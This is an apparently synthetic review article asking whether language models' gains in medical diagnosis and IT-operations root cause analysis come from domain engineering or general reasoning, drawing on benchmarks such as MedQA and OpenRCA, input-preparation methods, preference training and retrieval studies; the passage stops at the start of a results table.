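# Domain engineering or general reasoning: what explains language models' gains in medical and IT-operations diagnosis

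## The question, the two kinds of diagnosis and how a gain can be attributed

Diagnosis means inferring a hidden cause from incomplete evidence. A doctor works back from symptoms and test results to a disease, and an on-call engineer works back from error rates and log messages to the part of a computer system that failed. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, have become much better at both. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tested the methods of the time on American medical licensing questions, and none got more than 36.7% right, where guessing gives 25%. General-purpose models now pass such exams, some at close to expert level, according to *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Progress on computer failures came later. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test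 of 335 software failures, and its best system solved 11.34% of them. By November 2026, *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) reported 48.7% on the failures in a bank's software, one of the three systems in that test.

The cause of these gains is disputed. One possible cause is domain engineering, which is work people do specifically to improve a model's results in one field, such as preparing its input, writing rules for it or training it on data from the field. The other is general reasoning ability, which is the ability to draw conclusions from given information across unrelated fields. The answer matters to hospitals and IT departments because domain engineering costs money and may be wasted if the next general model does as well without it.

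### A patient and a network

One of the exam questions that Jin and colleagues print is about a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He has type 1 diabetes, his mother has rheumatoid arthritis, and he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Mexico. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows no bacteria. The options are chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and the correct answer is chlamydia. Chlamydia does not grow in a routine urine culture, so the negative result does not rule it out, and according to a standard textbook, infected men often have white cells in the urine without obvious inflammation of the urethra. The mother's illness might wrongly suggest lupus, which is also an autoimmune disease.

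The server failure comes from Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites. On 18 November 2025 its network began returning error pages. Engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused a routine query to return duplicate rows. The query generated a configuration file for detecting bots, and the duplicates doubled the file's size. The traffic-routing software could handle only 200 entries in that file and crashed when there were more. The database rebuilt the file every five minutes, sometimes correctly, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault. By coincidence, the company's status page, hosted on separate infrastructure, also went down. These symptoms led some of the team to suspect an attack. The team started investigating at 11:32 but was not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37.

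Ren and colleagues describe medical reasoning as a cycle of abduction (proposing causes that would explain the findings), deduction (predicting what else each cause would produce) and induction (weighing the accumulated evidence to settle on one). Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs*, divide clinical work into similar stages and emphasize the questions and tests doctors use to tell competing diagnoses apart. The Cloudflare engineers followed the same cycle, and their first hypothesis fitted the early evidence well but was wrong.

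In IT operations, diagnosis is called root cause analysis and means finding which component failed, how and when. Engineers work from telemetry, the metrics, logs and request traces that a computer system records about itself. As in medicine, there are many possible causes, and the most prominent symptom may be far from the actual one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a full disk on one machine. Every service on that machine stops responding, then the services that depend on them slow down, and a customer notices a fault several steps removed from the disk.

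### Public and private knowledge

The two fields differ in who holds the knowledge. Medical knowledge is largely public. Jin and colleagues had two physicians check 100 of the American exam questions against 18 widely used textbooks, and the physicians found enough evidence to answer 88. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) documents that makers of specialised medical models draw on similar sources, mainly research articles and clinical guidelines. Makers of general-purpose models can use the same texts and rarely disclose what they trained on, so a "general" model may have been trained on a great deal of medical text.

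Some knowledge of IT operations is public too, and any model can learn from manuals what a memory leak is. The rest is specific to one company, including which service calls which, what a normal reading looks like on a Tuesday night and what the operators check first. Lee and colleagues make this distinction, noting that a pretrained model has general knowledge of the field but not of the target system. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) lists the absence of documented domain knowledge among the reasons the task is hard. No textbook could have supplied the limit of 200 entries before Cloudflare published its account. Companies also restrict the sharing of telemetry, and much of the earlier research on language models and service failures used proprietary data that outsiders could not check.

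This suggests that a stronger general model should make domain engineering redundant more often in medicine than in IT operations. That is only a presumption, because patient records are also private and hospitals have local habits that journals don't describe.

### Three explanations for a better score

The case for domain engineering is clearest in OpenRCA, the test that Xu and colleagues built. According to Gopal and Krishnan, the strongest scores published before theirs came from RCAFlow, a system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for a model to follow. It solved 40.44% of the failures at the bank, 34.46% at an online market and 47.06% at a telecom company. Without its knowledge base, it solved 12.50%, 10.14% and 15.69%.

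An experiment by Lee and colleagues offers support for the general-reasoning explanation. They gave five models the same prompts for the same three systems. Two frontier models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 10.5% and 10.6% of the incidents, while three small models solved between 3.7% and 3.9%. Using a better model thus almost tripled accuracy with no change in the engineering, and a knowledge base slightly more than tripled it. Both explanations seem to have some merit, but the set-ups differ too much to rank them on these figures.

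A score can also rise without any improvement in diagnosis. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, is a concern for exam questions that are public online. Scoring methods can also produce false gains. Jeong and colleagues found that giving every model the same fixed prompt, and ignoring statistical uncertainty, made medical training look more useful than it was. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audits the practice of ranking root-cause methods by one score pooled over several systems. In OpenRCA, 51 of the 335 failures come from the telecom company, so a method could be the best choice there with little effect on its pooled score.

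### Where engineering enters a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. This pretraining stores facts and patterns in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and, in recent models, to reason at length before answering. A user then supplies a prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. Reading a prompt does not change the weights. The prompt must fit in the model's context window, the limit on how much text it can process at once. Half an hour of OpenRCA telemetry is roughly 2 GB in Gopal and Krishnan's extraction, far too much for any current model to read whole.

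Some domain engineering leaves the weights alone and changes what surrounds the model:

- Input preparation means selecting, summarising and formatting patient data or system data before the model reads it.
- Retrieval augmentation, or RAG, means searching a collection for relevant texts or past cases and adding them to the prompt.
- Written rules are instructions in the prompt on how to read the evidence or in what order to examine it.
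- An agent scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that gives it tools, steps and roles.

The rest changes the weights. The starting point is the base model, the general-purpose model from which developers make a specialised one.

- Continued pretraining is further next-word training of a finished model on a large body of domain text.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers, or given reasoning and answers, to example inputs.
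- Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding the better of the outputs it generates itself.
- Preference optimisation, usually by a method called DPO, trains a model on pairs of outputs to the same input so that the better one becomes more likely.

Developers of general models routinely use these techniques too. The techniques count as domain engineering only when someone applies them to improve a model's performance in a particular field, such as medicine or IT operations.

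### The two tests

Jin and colleagues assembled MedQA from real and mock licensing exams. Its English part has 12,723 four-option questions, including 1,273 in the test set. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and then required the most likely diagnosis, the right treatment, the next examination or something similar. MedQA therefore tests medical reasoning broadly, and diagnosis is a large part of it. The questions already include the findings and narrow the answer to four options, which removes much of what a doctor does. Ren and colleagues found a pronounced gap between models' exam results and their accuracy on decisions drawn from real hospital data.

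OpenRCA leaves much more of the work to the model. It contains 335 failures from the telecom company (51), the bank (136) and the online market (148), with 68.5 GB of telemetry. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 records from a yearly competition, reduced the larger datasets, and had three experienced engineers discard failures whose recorded cause was not visible in the telemetry. They describe the failures as real-world, while Lee and colleagues describe those at the bank as deliberately injected. For each question, the model is given a 30-minute window, the number of failures in it, and a list of possible components and reasons. It must identify one or more of three elements: the component, the reason and the time, which must be right to within a minute. It earns a point only if every requested element is correct. The share of questions that earn a point is exact-match accuracy, which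 papers on OpenRCA also call Correct, Exact or Full Score.

An agent can earn a point even when its explanation of the failure is wrong. One question asked only which component had failed at the bank between 23:00 and 23:30 on 6 March 2021. An agent running Claude 3.5 filtered the metrics for persistent anomalies, followed the request traces to a server called Tomcat01 and read its logs. It gave the cause as packet loss on Tomcat01. The recorded cause was network latency on that server, but the agent still got the point because it had named the right component. In the original study, no system solved any question that asked for all three elements.

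### Splitting a gain between model and engineering

Write A(m, e) for the accuracy of model m with engineering e. Let m0 be the weaker model and m1 the stronger, e0 a plain set-up and e1 the domain engineering under study. Then:

- the engineering effect for a model m is A(m, e1) − A(m, e0);
- the model effect under engineering e is A(m1, e) − A(m0, e);
- the interaction is A(m1, e1) − A(m1, e0) − A(m0, e1) + A(m0, e0).

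The interaction is the engineering effect for the stronger model minus the engineering effect for the weaker one. Medical statisticians use the same expression for trials in which patients receive both of two treatments, either one or neither, as Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, explain. The figures in this table are invented:

| | Plain set-up (e0) | Domain engineering (e1) | Engineering effect |
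|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (m0) | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Stronger model (m1) | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| Model effect | +25 points | +10 points | Interaction: −15 points |

Suppose the test has 100 incidents. The engineering alone solves 30 more of them, and the better model alone solves 25 more. Together they solve only 40 more, rather than the 55 expected if the two sets didn't overlap. In the simplest case, this is because either improvement alone would have solved the same 15 incidents. The overlap makes the two improvements substitutes, meaning that having one reduces the gain from adding the other.

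It also means that there is no single correct way to divide the 40 points between the engineering and the model. A team that adds the engineering first will credit it with 30 points and the later model upgrade with 10, while a team that upgrades the model first will credit the upgrade with 25 and the engineering with 15.

A positive interaction means that two factors are complements, as the model and the scaffold were in OpenRCA. Xu and colleagues ran models on sampled telemetry and then in a scaffold that let them write code to search all the telemetry. With the scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 3.88% of failures to 11.34%, or about 25 more, while Llama 3.1 went from 2.99% to 3.28%, or one more. The difference between these gains gives an interaction of about +7 percentage points, because the scaffold helped only a model able to use it.

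The sign of the interaction can mislead. A model that already scores 95% can gain at most five points from any engineering, so a ceiling can look like substitution. Walter and Belo also point out that interaction depends on the scale. Suppose engineering lifts a weak model from 10% to 20% and a strong one from 30% to 50% (invented figures again). The interaction is positive in points but negative in ratios, because the weak model's score doubled while the strong model's rose by two-thirds. Points seem the better choice here because they reflect how many more patients or incidents are diagnosed correctly.

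Attributing a gain requires matched comparisons, in which only one factor differs, but published comparisons often change both the model and the engineering. If a paper compares a specialised system on a new model with a plain older model, it reports A(m1, e1) − A(m0, e0), which is 40 points in the table, and a reader cannot tell whether the engineering contributed all of it or nothing. Comparing a specialised older model with a plain newer one has the same problem. In the table, that difference is five points, although the engineering raised the older model's score by 30. Jeong and colleagues found such mismatches in the medical literature, including a medical model built on Llama 2 that its makers had compared with GPT-4. They instead tested each medical model against its own base model, with the best prompt for each.

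The effects of different parts of the engineering also need to be separated. Gopal and Krishnan observe that researchers routinely change the procedure a model follows and the knowledge it receives at the same time. To separate the two, they give every version of their system the same evidence. A newer model may also do better because it knows more rather than because it reasons better, and distinguishing these explanations requires other metrics.

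Few studies test every model in every set-up. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) examined 166 leaderboard runs of coding agents and found that most could not be used to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because 93 models appeared in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds had only one model. Among the runs that did cross models with scaffolds, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the particular pairing for 5%. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. The harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores. This figure does not estimate how much engineering for diagnosis adds, because the harnesses were mostly general products such as Codex and Claude Code, and the tasks ranged from clinical calculations to insurance paperwork.

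## Preparing the input: choosing and describing the evidence

Half an hour of telemetry does not fit in a prompt, so a program has to choose what the model reads. Patient records are smaller, but someone still decides which results to include and in what order and form. These choices can change the diagnosis even when the model stays the same. Lee and colleagues measured this in the most detail, because they varied the input, the training and the model's size on one set of computer failures.

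### From telemetry to text

Most systems that use language models for root cause analysis prepare telemetry in roughly the same way. A program first divides it into signals. A metric signal is one measurement of one component over time, such as processor use on a server. A log signal is all the messages of one type that a component writes, where messages that differ only in details such as identifiers and numbers count as the same type. A trace signal is all the calls to one component, with their durations.

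The program then calculates an anomaly score for each signal. For a metric, this is the z-score:

z = |v − μ| / σ

Here v is the most unusual value during the incident window, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over a comparison period, typically the few minutes around the window. The program keeps a metric only if its score exceeds a threshold, normally 3. For logs, the score is the number of messages containing words such as "error" or "fatal", and for traces it is the number of slow calls. The program keeps a log or trace signal if it has at least one such message or call.

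Finally, the program groups the remaining signals by component. Every component with at least one signal becomes a candidate. The program lists the candidates with their signals and scores, and adds the question and a map of which components call which. The model can choose only from this list of candidates, and it can judge each one only by the signals and scores next to it.

### Why the largest anomaly is usually the wrong one

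Lee and colleagues tested this on the bank's failures in OpenRCA, using the input program of an existing system, OpsAgent. The true cause was on the list of candidates in 99% of incident windows, but it had the largest anomaly score in only 8%.

To find out why, they divided the fault-free time into ten-minute windows and ran the same program on those. One metric, the memory used by Java software on the server Tomcat01, crossed the threshold in 97% of them. This memory fills up and empties every five minutes as the software clears out data it no longer needs, a process called garbage collection. The five minutes before a window don't capture the cycle's full range, so the program underestimates how much the metric normally varies.

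In an invented example, memory use averages 50% in the short comparison period, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a routine peak of 70% has a z-score of 4 and counts as an anomaly. If the standard deviation over ten days is 12 points, the same peak has a z-score of about 1.7 and doesn't count as one. In the real data, taking the mean and standard deviation from the whole fault-free period cut the false-alarm rate for this metric from 97% to 4%.

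Another metric on the same server, cache memory, crossed the threshold in only 17 windows over the ten days, and 13 of those fell within incidents, so a crossing was strong evidence of a fault. The prompt presented both metrics in the same format, with nothing to show that one crossed the threshold constantly and the other rarely.

Logs and traces had similar problems. Java writes a message containing the words "Allocation Failure" at every routine garbage collection, and the keyword filter matched this message in 82–87% of fault-free windows. For traces, the program calculated its limit for slow calls from the incident window itself, so some calls always exceeded it.

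### The Expected Outlier Baseline

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to count the false alarms and put the count in the prompt. They call it the Expected Outlier Baseline, or EOB. For a signal s, it is

r(s) = Pr[φ(s; W′) > τ]

where W′ ranges over the fault-free windows, φ is the anomaly score and τ is the threshold. In other words, it is the share of fault-free windows in which the signal would have raised an alarm. For a log signal, it is the share of fault-free windows in which that type of message appears. Traces have no EOB, and the program instead reports how the average duration of calls compares with its fault-free level.

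The EOB works roughly like the reference range on a laboratory report. The prompt now includes a phrase such as "fires in 0.39 % of normal windows" next to each metric's anomaly score. It also gives the time each metric first crossed the threshold, which helps with questions about when a failure began.

The EOB also determines the order of the candidates. The program ranks each component by its rarest metric signal (the one with the smallest r(s)) and lists the component with the lowest value first. If two components tie, the one with the larger anomaly score goes first. For example, a server with a z-score of 4 on a metric that raises an alarm in 0.4% of fault-free windows now ranks above a server with a z-score of 30 on a metric that does so in 97%. At the bank, the first candidate was the true cause in two-thirds of incidents.

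A model still has to interpret the evidence after the candidates are ordered, because most questions also ask for the reason or the time. When the researchers returned the first candidate as the answer, they solved 7.1% of the bank's incidents and none at the telecom company or the online market.

### Training the final choice

The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion weights, for most of the work. With the old prompt, it tended to analyse the evidence sensibly and then give an answer that ignored the analysis. The researchers collected 640 of its answers to incidents at the bank, had Claude Opus 5 classify the reasoning, and reviewed the results themselves. Qwen3-4B considered several candidates in every answer, but in 76% of answers it justified its choice by a large anomaly score, and in 68% its choice did not match its own account of how the failure had spread.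 Adding a worked example to the prompt helped mainly when the example named the right component.

The researchers therefore used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model on its final choices. The model first answered each training incident many times. A program cut its reasoning off partway, and the model continued from the same point 16 times. If some continuations reached the right answer and others did not, the right and wrong ones formed training pairs. If none did, the researchers gave the model a hint about the answer, let it try again, and removed the hint from the prompt before training. Further pairs taught the model to prefer the more complete of two partly correct answers. The training applied only to the text after the cut, so it targeted the decision rather than the earlier analysis. Claude Opus 5 checked the preferred answers for errors, so the small model depended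 on a large one during training.

One incident comes from AIOps 2025, a separate set of faults that engineers injected into an online shop. At 18:11, the available memory on one machine became abnormal, which almost never happened in normal operation. The shop's customer-facing frontend logged two errors because calls to other services had failed, but it was responding faster than usual. The untrained model's published answer included all of this but identified the frontend as the cause. The trained model ruled out the frontend because its speed was normal, and correctly identified the machine. The untrained model mentioned the machine in seven of its eight attempts but chose it in one, while the trained model chose it in all eight.

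### Dividing the gain

The following table gives exact-match accuracy on OpenRCA. The Qwen figures are averages over its three systems, with each system counting equally.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | New prompt and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 20% | 33% |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 26% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.5% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.6% | not reported | not reported |

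The 4% is the mean of 6.5% at the telecom company, 2.5% at the bank and 3.8% at the online market. From there, the new prompt added about 16 points and the training another 13, so the prompt accounts for a little over half of the small model's gain. This split depends on counting the prompt first, because Lee and colleagues did not report what the same training would achieve with the old prompt. The new prompt introduced better means and standard deviations, the EOB, a new order and the starting times all at once, so any of these could have produced most of the 16 points.

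Increasing model size helped less than training. Going from 4 to 14 billion weights added six points without training and one point with it, while training added 13 points to the smaller model and eight to the larger one, an interaction of −5 points. Size and training therefore look like partial substitutes, but training did not make up for very small size. Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights reached only 19–20% even after training, no better than the untrained 4B model. Training also raised Gemma 4 E4B, a model from another family, from 18% to 30%, so the benefit is not limited to Qwen.

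A small model with a good prompt scored 20%, compared with about 10.5% for a frontier model with a bad one. The gap is large enough to be suggestive, but the two models may not have been tested on the same incidents. The Qwen figures come from 137 incidents that the researchers held back from training (21 at the telecom company, 56 at the bank and 60 at the online market). The researchers say they ran the frontier models on the three datasets, but don't specify whether they used those 137 incidents or all 335. The percentages don't show which set they used, because no whole number of correct answers out of 137 or 335 gives 10.5% or 10.6%. The figures must therefore involve some kind of averaging.

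The more serious gap is that the table has no result for Claude Opus 5 with the new prompt. If it scored 25%, better input would largely remove the need for a better model. If it scored 60%, the two would complement each other strongly, and a hospital or IT department would want both.

The averages also combine very different results from the three systems. The trained 4B model solved 48.7% of incidents at the bank, 39.3% at the telecom company and only 11.9% at the online market, where it tied with OpsAgent, a trained system built on a 14B model. Nearly half of the market questions involve two simultaneous failures. The test sets are also small. One incident at the telecom company changes the score there by almost five points and the three-system average by 1.6 points, so the difference between 33% and 34% is not meaningful.

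### Moving to unseen systems

Training produced an adapter, a small set of weights added to the base model. Lee and colleagues tested the adapter trained at the bank on four datasets from other systems, without further training. They compared it with FoundRoot, a 14B model trained for root cause analysis that had not been trained on these datasets either.

| Dataset (incidents) | All elements correct: bank adapter | All elements correct: FoundRoot | Right component: bank adapter | Right component: FoundRoot |
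|---|---|---|---|---|
| DejaVu-A (63) | 10.7% | 1.6% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| DejaVu-B (90) | 6.4% | 0.0% | 40.4% | 38.9% |
| Eadro-SN (10) | 70.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| GAIA (255) | no labels | no labels | 68.6% | 88.6% |

The adapter looks much better than FoundRoot on complete diagnoses. However, FoundRoot's developers trained it only to rank components, and Lee and colleagues added the questions about reason and time to its prompt. At ranking components, the two score about the same on three datasets. On GAIA, which is larger than the other three combined and has labels only for the component, the adapter scores 20 points lower than FoundRoot.

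This test also doesn't show how much the training carried over. The researchers built a new fault-free profile for each system and reused only the adapter. They give no scores for the untrained Qwen3-4B with the new prompt on these datasets. The starting times in the prompt probably explain much of the result on DejaVu-A, where the bank adapter gave the right time in 79.6% of cases and FoundRoot in 12.7%. The input preparation clearly works on new systems, at least as a procedure that engineers can repeat, but it is less certain that the learned judgement does.

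The profiles also have practical limits. Building one requires the times of past incidents, though not their causes. The researchers used fault-free windows from both before and after each incident, whereas an engineer diagnosing a live failure has only earlier data. They didn't test profiles built from earlier data alone. When they kept only about half a day of fault-free windows nearest each incident, accuracy fell by at most 3.4 points on average, but with only 1.7 hours it fell by 29.1 points at the bank. A profile can also go out of date when the software or its workload changes.

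### Leaving only the judgement to the model

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) partly shows what stronger models can do with well-prepared telemetry. The system uses ordinary code to find the evidence and general-purpose models, without further training, to interpret it.

The code compares each metric with its own behaviour over the whole day. It uses different tests for different kinds of metric, since a jump from zero to almost zero is large in relative terms but means little. It then writes evidence cards, each describing one component and one type of resource. A card gives the anomaly's start time, the metrics that support it and some possible reasons. The code also moves evidence to the right level, so if several programs on one machine slow down together, it adds a card for the machine. The model reads the cards and can look up details with a few tools, but it cannot run its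 own code on the raw telemetry.

Of all 335 OpenRCA failures, EviRCA solved 43.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40.6% with Qwen3.7-Plus. The same two models solved between 13.1% and 15.2% in the set-ups from the original OpenRCA study. The engineering raised the share solved by 25 to 29 percentage points over the better of the old set-ups, while switching models changed it by about three. The two models are of similar strength, though, so this difference doesn't show how much a much better model would add. EviRCA changes the tools and instructions as well as the evidence, so its gain isn't due to input preparation alone.

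One of the old set-ups is a useful control because it gave the model samples only from metrics that engineers had chosen in advance as likely to be informative. The model still solved no more than 15.2%. It seems to need both the right metrics and a description of what is abnormal about them and when it began. The cards include that description, unlike samples of raw values.

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. At the telecom company, accuracy fell by 45.1 points without the traces and by 37.3 points without the step that groups evidence by machine. Machine faults there often barely affect the machine's own metrics and show up only as delays in the programs it hosts. At the bank, removing any single part lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points. How much a preparation step helps therefore depends heavily on how the monitored system records its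 failures.

Some of this engineering is specific to each system, because someone has to describe its files, its components, how they fit together and which kinds of fault each resource can have. The model also gets a short paragraph of advice. Removing this advice lowered the score by 11.8 points at the telecom company, made no difference at the online market and slightly improved results at the bank, so it accounts for little of the overall gain.

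The true component was missing from the cards in 22.5% of the single failures that EviRCA got wrong. In most of the others, the model had the evidence but misjudged it, most often by choosing a component that the failure had affected and that showed a stronger anomaly than the source. Lee and colleagues found something similar at the bank. Better reasoning could help with these errors, but perhaps not by much. Depending on the system, the two models both failed on 81–87% of the incidents that at least one of them got wrong, and some of the evidence may be ambiguous, for example between network delay and lost packets. At the online market, the true component was missing from the cards in 89.6% of the network failures that EviRCA got wrong, so no model could have diagnosed those failures from the cards.

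EviRCA shares some of the weaknesses of the fault-free profiles. Its whole-day comparison includes data from after the failure, and EviRCA relies on OpenRCA for the number of failures and the lists of possible components and reasons.

### Patient records: order, quantity and filtering

Medical data has an advantage over telemetry because laboratory results usually come with a reference range, but early models could hardly use it. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, tested Llama 2 and several models derived from it, all now long out of date, on the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). Given a test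 result and its reference range, and asked whether the result was low, normal or high, Llama 2 Chat correctly classified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones.

The order of the evidence also affected the models' accuracy. Hager and colleagues put all of a patient's findings in the prompt and varied the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. Reordering changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18.0 points. For the other two models tested, the largest changes on any disease were 7.9 and 5.4 points.

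More evidence often made the diagnosis worse. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it received only the laboratory results along with the patient's history, and its accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points when it received only the imaging reports. A doctor couldn't use this in practice, because the best single test and the best order for presenting the evidence differed between diseases, so the doctor would have to suspect the right disease before preparing the input. Removing all the normal laboratory results is more practical because it doesn't require that guess, and it also generally improved accuracy.

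### What newer models still need

More recent tests suggest that the form of a patient's record now matters much less, provided that the model receives the whole record at once. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to diagnose 546 emergency admissions, also from MIMIC-IV, covering the same four diseases and eight others. Across 14 variations in the order of the options, the wording of the questions and the format of the record, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points from its normal 86.5%. Unlike a typical language model, their main model outputs a probability for each option instead of text. A general language model used in the same way scored 87.2%. The tests do not show how either model would respond to the variations when writing free text.

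Other tests point in the same direction:

- *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) rewrote 400 real cases in six styles of speech and gave them to eight models in two languages. Style made no difference to the accuracy of frontier models when they received the complete record at once.
- *NPCBench* (2026) changed the order of records in questions about the care of patients with one type of throat cancer. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for 19 models, and Gemini-3.1 gained 3.0 points. These were decisions about care in general, not only diagnoses.
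- *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) added up to five irrelevant earlier reports to chest X-ray cases. GPT-5's score fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85, while general-purpose open models were the most sensitive.

The last result suggests that stronger models need less filtering. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which compared ways of presenting patients' medication histories, suggests the same. Models with up to 8 billion weights did best with a readable narrative, and a model with 70 billion did best with the raw, deeply nested data format. Tuning the format for a small model would therefore have made the larger one perform worse. The task was checking medication lists, so this is only indirect evidence about diagnosis.

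None of these studies repeated Hager and colleagues' experiment with old and new models side by side. Differences in the cases and tasks could explain some of the improvement, but they are unlikely to explain all of a change from 18 points to two or three.

Order still matters when evidence arrives gradually. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 published cases to nine models one observation at a time. After each observation, the model had to wait for more or commit to a diagnosis. Rearranging the early observations changed the outcome in 29.0–52.9% of cases, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis or gave a diagnosis under only one of the two orders, so these figures don't measure lost accuracy.

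The order of the observations changed the models' answers more than the probabilities they assigned to each diagnosis. When a model reached the deciding observation in both orders, it assigned similar probabilities to the ten possible diagnoses. Order seems to have mainly affected when the model settled on an answer. Misleading evidence had a more direct effect, with strongly misleading observations lowering accuracy by up to 26.7 points compared with weakly misleading ones. All nine models were open, so frontier models may be less affected by order and misleading evidence.

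A similar problem arises when a model has to ask for its evidence. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), the best predictor of a correct answer was whether the model had obtained all the facts it needed, and the second best was whether it had asked for them in the order that clinical pathways recommend. These are correlations, and a better model might both gather evidence well and answer correctly without one causing the other.

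Accuracy still depends heavily on which evidence the model receives. Bao and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time from the finished records and repeated the diagnosis. Without CT reports, accuracy fell by 24.4 points among the patients who had them. Among pancreatitis patients with results for lipase and amylase, the enzymes whose levels indicate the disease, accuracy fell by 54.1 points without those results. Leaving out routine blood tests, the physical examination or vital signs changed accuracy by 1.3 points or less. Better reasoning can't make up for a missing test when nothing else in the record distinguishes one disease from another.

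Strong evidence can also mislead, as a large anomaly score can in telemetry. In four of the 546 admissions, the system gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. One patient had pancreatitis, but the ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the system gave that as its diagnosis.

### When preparation gives away the answer

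Preparing a patient's record can raise a score for the wrong reason. Researchers usually take the patient's history from the discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured how much this helps by describing the same 1,053 emergency admissions in different ways. Four fairly small models had to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. Their average accuracy was:

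- 25.4% with a reconstruction of what staff knew on arrival, based on the initial assessment and the patient's earlier medical history;
- 39.7% with a summary of the kind that benchmarks use, which a language model had written from the records;
- 45.3% with the history from the discharge summary.

The style of the text explains little of this. When Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite the arrival information as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Deleting diagnosis names from every version left the gaps unchanged, because other words still pointed to the answer. For example, doctors who know a patient has bleeding in the gut will probably mention melena, black stools caused by the bleeding. A repeat of the test on other patients from the same database found somewhat smaller gaps of 11.1 and 18.1 points.

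These gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because patients could have reported some of the extra details on arrival. The database contains no notes from that moment to show which ones. Still, the gaps are several times larger than the effects of order and format in the recent tests of complete records. If summarising discharge notes raises a model's score, the gain may come more from hints in the summary than from better diagnosis.

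*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) removes one source of hindsight from Hager and colleagues' test. It labels each physical examination as taken at admission or at discharge, so that researchers can leave out the later findings. Leaving them out did not lower any model's accuracy. But the patient's history stayed in the prompt, and the history made the largest difference in Zhu and colleagues' test.

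## Retrieving past cases and reference texts

Even a well-prepared record may lack information needed for the diagnosis, such as a recent treatment guideline or the history of a particular server. Retrieval augmentation can supply it. In medicine, searching textbooks and research abstracts barely helps the strongest models on exam questions and published cases, and can make them worse. In IT operations, searching past incidents can help a great deal, but the model may just be copying the answer from an earlier incident.

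### From a question to a prompt

A typical retrieval system works in five steps:

1. Indexing: a program splits the collection into passages and stores them.
2. Embedding: a small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Search: the program turns the question into a vector q in the same way and finds the passages whose vectors d have the highest cosine similarity, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖).
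4. Insertion: the program adds the best few passages to the prompt, usually before the question.
5. Answer: the model reads the passages and the question, and responds.

Many systems also search for words shared with the query, because embeddings can miss an exact drug name or error code. They then have to merge the two ranked lists. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method that gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points for its rank r in each list and adds the points. A passage ranked third in both lists gets 0.0317 points, more than the 0.0307 for a passage ranked first in one list and tenth in the other.

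Retrieved text can help in different ways. For the man with painful urination, a textbook passage could supply the missing fact that chlamydia doesn't grow in a routine urine culture. The record of an earlier patient with the same symptoms could show how a doctor worked out the diagnosis. If that record ends with the word "chlamydia", the model can also copy this answer label without following the doctor's reasoning. In IT operations, the equivalents are a page from a manual, an engineer's account of a past failure and the name of the server that failed.

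### Early gains in medicine

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. They built a set of 7,663 multiple-choice questions called MIRAGE and a retrieval system called MedRAG, which searched research abstracts, textbooks, clinical articles and Wikipedia. They reported that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms. That was the gain for GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose from 60.7% to 71.6%, or about 11 percentage points.

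| Question set | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
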